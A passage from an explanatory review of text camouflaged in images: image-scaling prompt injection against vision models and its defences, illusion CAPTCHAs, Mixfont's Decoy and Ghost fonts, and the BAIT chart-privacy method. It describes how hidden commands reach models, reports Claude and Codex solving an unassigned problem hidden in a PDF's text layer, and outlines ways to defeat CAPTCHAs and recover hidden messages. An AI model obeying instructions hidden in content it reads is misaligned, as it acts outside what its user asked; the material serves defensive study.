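In both rows, Gemini 3 Flash acted on about 6% of the instructions it noticed, so the extra actions came from noticing more instructions. If that share also stayed constant elsewhere, a method that helped a model read more hidden text would increase the number of hidden commands it acts on by roughly the same factor. With Tu and colleagues' SMSP method, Qwen3-VL-8B read about six and a half times as many camouflaged characters. The 6% figure is based on only 7 and 12 actions, so these results are a reason to test the risk rather than an estimate of it.

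That test would hide instructions in some pictures, give a model each original together with its shrunken copies, as the remedies do, and count how often the model obeys. Zhao and colleagues showed the originals and the shrunken copies separately when they measured reading. Peng and colleagues and the other developers of remedies measured reading or detection, not obedience. Training a model to read camouflaged text from the original raises the same question, since the model can then read the instructions without the shrunken copies.

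An attacker's potential gain depends on what the model is allowed to do. A moderation model that only labels pictures can't email anyone's calendar to an attacker, but a hidden sentence could cause it to label a picture safe. An assistant with access to email and files could do more harm if misled, and it has less need to read words hidden in scenery, so extra views of an image are harder to justify there.

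### Defences

For image-scaling attacks, the most direct defence is to stop shrinking images and limit the size of uploads. If images must be shrunk, Trail of Bits recommends always showing the user the image that the model receives, including in command-line tools. Anyone who looks at the smaller copy can then see the hidden text. This preview works less well when an agent processes hundreds of images unattended, and it doesn't help with an image like InkJect's, which would look just as blank in the preview.

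Another option is to repair the resizing step. Quiring and colleagues developed a filter that cleans the pixels a resizing method relies on, and they report that it prevents every variant of the attack. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) later found that software can reliably detect attacks that replace the whole shrunken image, even when the attacker adapts to the detector. Trail of Bits advises against relying on a less vulnerable resizing method. The filter and careful averaging probably won't stop Zhao and colleagues' pictures, because their text lies in the coarse layout that good resizing preserves. In their tests, blurring, compression and three other simple treatments left their attack's success rate between 67% and 69%, versus 68% without them.

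Comparing a picture at different sizes worked better. Zhao and colleagues' detector, ScaleGuard, has a model read the full-size picture and nine smaller versions, and rejects the picture if text consistently appears in the smaller versions but not in the full-size one. It cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 pictures, and from 42.5% to 15.0% on 40 pictures after the attackers had one round of practice against it. It rejected none of the 70 harmless pictures in the first test, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. The model also has to read each picture ten times.

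ScaleGuard suggests a safer way to use extra views of an image in moderation. Text that appears only in small copies of the image is a useful warning sign, whether it is a slur, an advertisement or a command. A model without access to tools could transcribe the copies and pass the text to ordinary software or a human reviewer, so the model making decisions never receives the hidden words as part of its instructions. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement on camouflaged text.

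More broadly, a model should treat text in images as data that it can report, and should follow instructions only from its user. Telling a model to follow this rule isn't enough, because the user's request and the text in the picture reach it through the same kind of input. Trail of Bits therefore recommends that the user explicitly confirm any sensitive action before text in an image can trigger it. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the summary of a Black Hat Europe talk on the same attack, also recommends the action selector pattern, in which a model can only choose from a fixed list of actions.

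The line between data and instructions isn't always clear, however. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave the AI assistants Claude and Codex an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for worked answers. The page showed five questions and an optional challenge, but the file's text layer, which software extracts and readers don't see, contained another problem. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. The hidden text looked like part of the assigned work, not an order to leak data or ignore the user. A confirmation step for sensitive actions therefore wouldn't have caught it, but showing the user the extracted text would have.

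## CAPTCHAs and fonts meant for people only

Text that people can read but AI models can't could help a website keep out bots or help a writer keep a message from machines. Researchers and designers have made pictures for both purposes. These fool leading models that get no warning, but most of the protection disappears once an attacker knows the trick. The designs also shut out some people.

### A CAPTCHA made of hidden words

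A CAPTCHA is a test, such as typing distorted letters or picking out traffic lights, that a website uses to tell people from automated programs. Many CAPTCHAs no longer work well. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, used free models that run locally to solve 58% of one type of Google's reCAPTCHA challenge and 43.5% of another. They suggest that visual CAPTCHAs may no longer be useful.

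Ding, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *IllusionCAPTCHA*, proposed illusion images as a replacement. Their system builds a challenge in three steps:

1. A generator based on ControlNet blends a simple word, such as "sun", or a well-known sight, such as the Eiffel Tower, into a scene such as a forest. It makes 50 versions at a conditioning strength of 1.5, and the system keeps the one least similar to the plain picture.
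2. The system writes four possible answers. One names the hidden content, one repeats the prompt for the scene, and two describe the scene at length.
3. The question asks for the "true and detailed" answer, because models tend to prefer long descriptions.

The table compares this test with existing CAPTCHAs. It gives the percentage of challenges each model solved and the percentage of 23 people who passed on the first attempt.

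| Challenge | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing pictures (reCAPTCHA, hCaptcha) | 30.4 | 40.0 | 33.3–36.7 |
| Reasoning puzzles (five kinds) | 21.7 | 0–46.7 | 0–26.7 |
| IllusionCAPTCHA | 87.0 | 0 | 0 |

The models failed to name the hidden content in any of 30 pictures. When choosing among four answers, they picked the intended wrong one every time on both attempts. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o could make out the shape of a hidden character but couldn't name it, even with a hint.

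Of 23 people, 20 succeeded on the first attempt, so the true rate is plausibly between about 68% and 95%. Most failures came from people who recognised a television character but didn't know its name, so eyesight was not the cause.

The human scores that Ding and colleagues report for older CAPTCHAs look too low. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, cite earlier measurements in which paid human solvers got 80% to 90% right on the first try. Ding and colleagues copied the older challenges into a questionnaire and marked the correct answers by hand, which may have made them harder to pass. IllusionCAPTCHA is probably about as easy for people as existing tests, rather than three times easier.

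### Passing the test without reading the picture

Random guessing among four answers would succeed 25% of the time with one try and 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³) with three. The models scored zero only because they chose the decoy answers, so the test depends on the attacker's model making a predictable mistake.

Ding and colleagues say that three of the four answers describe the visible scene, so the remaining one must be the hidden content. An attacker who knows this could write a program that picks out the odd answer from the wording alone, without opening the picture. Ding and colleagues report no test of this attack. They could block it by using other plausible hidden words as wrong answers, but a model would then only have to match a faint shape to one of four candidates, which is much easier than transcribing it.

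Shrinking the pictures might also work, as it did for most of the four-letter words that Liu and colleagues hid at the same nominal strength of 1.5. IllusionCAPTCHA's words are just as short, but the generators may differ, so a strength of 1.5 may not have the same effect in both.

There doesn't seem to be a published attack on IllusionCAPTCHA itself. Wang and colleagues mention it but didn't include it when they tested seven models on 18 kinds of CAPTCHA. The nearest evidence about newer models comes from *CaptchaBench* (2025), which blends Chinese characters into scenes with a similar kind of generator. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and three other models correctly read all ten of its sample pictures. This evidence is weak because ten showcase pictures are a small sample and the generator follows the edges of each character, which may leave its strokes unusually crisp.

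*CaptchaBench* then added noise designed to mislead models, which misread 97.9% to 99.5% of the characters, depending on the method. It reports no test of whether people could still read the characters. Ding and colleagues are sceptical of this approach because noise that fools one model often fails to fool another.

Wang and colleagues recommend exploiting a different weakness, models' difficulty in pointing to exact places in an image. Models could easily choose the tiles that showed a certain animal, and GPT-5 passed more than 95% of the time. When the task was to click within 15 pixels of every visible eye of the animal, GPT-5 scored 0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 23.3%. Blurring or shrinking the picture wouldn't help models with that task. However, Wang and colleagues argue that people would find it easy but didn't test any, and all of the models date from 2025.

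### Decoy Font

Mixfont, a type company that makes AI design tools, released two "anti-AI" fonts in July 2026. Decoy Font, the typeface behind DecoyBench, draws a false message in sharp outlines over a true one in soft shading. Mixfont's founder, Eric Lu, tried red and blue before choosing grey as the most legible colour, according to Dezeen's *Decoy Font protects messages from being read by AI* (2026). In Lu's demonstration, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 read "binge shows" in an image whose soft letters spell "sleep early".

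Writers can choose both messages in a web tool, or install a font that pairs whatever they type with gibberish outlines. Some chatbots treated the gibberish as suspicious and offered to help analyse the picture.

The font described in Literary Hub's *A new font promises to hide your text from AI* disguises text only in pictures, such as screenshots. The article presents it as protection from AI crawlers, the programs that collect text from websites, but a web page that uses the font still contains the message as ordinary characters, which a crawler reads without drawing the letters.

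Users tested pictures of this kind in the Hacker News thread *Decoy Font*, started by ray__. The table gives some of the results.

| What the user did | Model | What the model read |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the text | ChatGPT and Gemini Pro | the outlines only |
| Added that there was a second, hidden text | GPT-5.6 | both texts |
| Added that there was a second, hidden text | Gemini | the outlines and part of the soft text |
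| Added that there was a second, hidden text | Claude | the outlines only |
| Asked whether it could read "both messages" | Gemini Flash | both, with one extra letter |
| Asked it to "look closely" | GPT-5.5, through an AI agent | both texts |
| Shrank the picture to 150 × 150 pixels | Gemma E4B | the soft text |

These are anecdotes, and they conflict with DecoyBench, where six models read at most 1% of the soft texts even with detailed instructions. Many users tried Mixfont's own sample pictures, which were already online with their solutions, and that may partly explain the difference. In one reply, GPT-5.6 Sol named the font and explained how it worked, so it may have drawn on a published description. But another user made a new picture, and GPT found the soft word when asked to look for a hidden message. GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't tested in DecoyBench, and a chat app may also be able to edit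 pictures or search the web.

When simply asked to read text in Decoy Font, AI models usually returned the decoy, but with a hint they often found the real message. The font can therefore mislead an assistant that is given a screenshot without a hint, but it offers little protection against someone who suspects there is a second text.

### Ghost Font

Ghost Font, which Mixfont released shortly before Decoy Font, uses motion instead of shading to hide letters. It produces a short video of black and white dots, and the dots inside each letter move differently from those around them, as Critical Playground's *Ghost Font Rethinks Machine Vision* explains. People see the letters while the video plays, but a paused frame looks like static, so a screenshot doesn't contain the message.

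Mixfont's *Ghost Font* reports that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro spent 19 minutes on a screenshot and then reported a message that wasn't there. Since an AI agent that can run code could analyse the whole video, Lu added a faint decoy message to every clip. Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found the decoy but missed the moving text until Lu told them exactly which technique to look for. ChatGPT and Gemini also found only the decoy when a reporter tested them for Creative Bloq's *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI*.

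Blurring a frame doesn't reveal the moving message, but comparing two frames does. If the background moves a distance v between frames, a program can shift the second frame back by v and subtract the first:

D(x) = |F₂(x + v) − F₁(x)|

F₁ and F₂ are the two frames, with black dots as 0 and white dots as 1. In the background, each dot lines up with itself, so D is 0. Inside the letters, the dots have moved differently, so the program compares unrelated dots, which differ about half the time. Averaging D over several pairs of frames turns the letters grey on a black background. The program can find v by trying many shifts and keeping the one with the smallest total difference.

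Users recovered the message this way with about 20 lines of code. Some reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable worked out a similar method from the video without being told about it. Many of the other reported successes are unreliable because the sample message is "GHOST FONT" and the decoy reads "WRITTEN IN GHOST FONT", so a user could easily mistake a model's reading of the decoy for the real message.

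### Hiding a chart from the next seat

The same principle can separate near viewers from distant ones, with no AI involved. *BAIT* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to protect charts on phone screens from onlookers. Decoy Font puts the true message in the coarse layer, whereas BAIT puts the real chart in fine detail and overlays a blurred decoy chart of the same type and similar colours. Software generates many combinations of brightness, colour and blur, simulates how each would look from near and far, and picks the one that most resembles the real chart up close and the decoy from a distance.

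Cheng and colleagues tested it with 32 people and a 6.67-inch phone. Some acted as the phone's owner, 30 cm away, and the others as onlookers at 90 cm. They had up to five seconds to view each chart, and afterwards picked the one they had seen from four options.

| Chart | Owners who picked the real chart | Onlookers who picked the real chart |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 99% | 99% |
| Protected by BAIT | 96% | 4% |

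Guessing would give 25%, so the onlookers were picking a wrong chart, not just failing to see the real one. The phone's pixels are small enough to make this possible. A pattern that repeats every four pixels has about 20 cycles per degree at 30 cm but 61 at 90 cm, which is above the average limit of 47 for sharp sight.

The onlookers didn't know about the decoys, while the owners knew how the method worked. An onlooker who photographed the screen with a zoom lens would presumably recover the fine detail. BAIT also doesn't protect against an AI model with a screenshot, since the real chart is in the layer that models read best.

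### How long the protection lasts

Lu expects models to catch up, and told Dezeen that AI might read Decoy Font easily within a few months. Mixfont's page gives the precedent of ZXX, a typeface the designer Sang Mun released in 2013, which buried letters under noise and false marks so that text-recognition software couldn't read them. ChatGPT 5.5 read a sample of it from a single prompt, in its fastest mode.

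The weakness behind camouflaged text has lasted longer than that example might suggest. Illusion images spread in 2023, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still read few of the SquintBench pictures in October 2026. No one seems to have published a test of IllusionCAPTCHA or Mixfont's fonts on the models released since then. But attackers on a CAPTCHA can choose their own tools, and Squint OPSD shows that training on fewer than 6,000 examples can remove most of the weakness from a small open model. One person could train such a model and share it.

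Retries also help the attacker. A program that passes 40% of the time on a single attempt has a 78% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A website must allow several attempts if people sometimes fail, so its test works only if models very rarely pass on a single attempt.

For keeping a message secret, Lu recommends encryption instead, which doesn't depend on what a model can see.

### People the designs leave out

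Many blind people use screen readers, programs that read the text on a page aloud. These programs can't read a message that exists only as a picture. If the author adds a text description for blind readers, a crawler can collect it too, as a user in the Hacker News thread pointed out.

On a web-standards mailing list in 2015, Doty objected to a font that replaced the characters on a page with others and drew them to look like the originals. Screen-reader users couldn't read the text. Decoy Font's font file leaves the real characters in the page, so screen readers can still read them, but crawlers can too.

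People with partial sight face different problems with each design. With Decoy Font, one user in the thread saw "SORRY ROBOT" with reading glasses on and "HAPPY HUMAN" without them. Others could see only the decoy, and one found that a dark background made it stand out. Mixfont admits that Ghost Font is also "pretty hard for humans to read".

BAIT could mislead a phone owner with poor eyesight. Someone with 20/60 vision sees about as much detail at 30 cm as a person with 20/20 vision sees at 90 cm, and nearly all the onlookers at 90 cm picked the wrong chart. The study can't show how often this would happen, because its laboratory participants were 23 to 34 years old and all had normal or corrected vision.

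Ding and colleagues found that people of different ages and from different countries may differ in how well they identify illusion images. They attribute this to culture and suggest hiding everyday things such as fruit, which would help people who don't recognise a cartoon character. They don't propose an alternative for blind users or report how participants with poor sight did.
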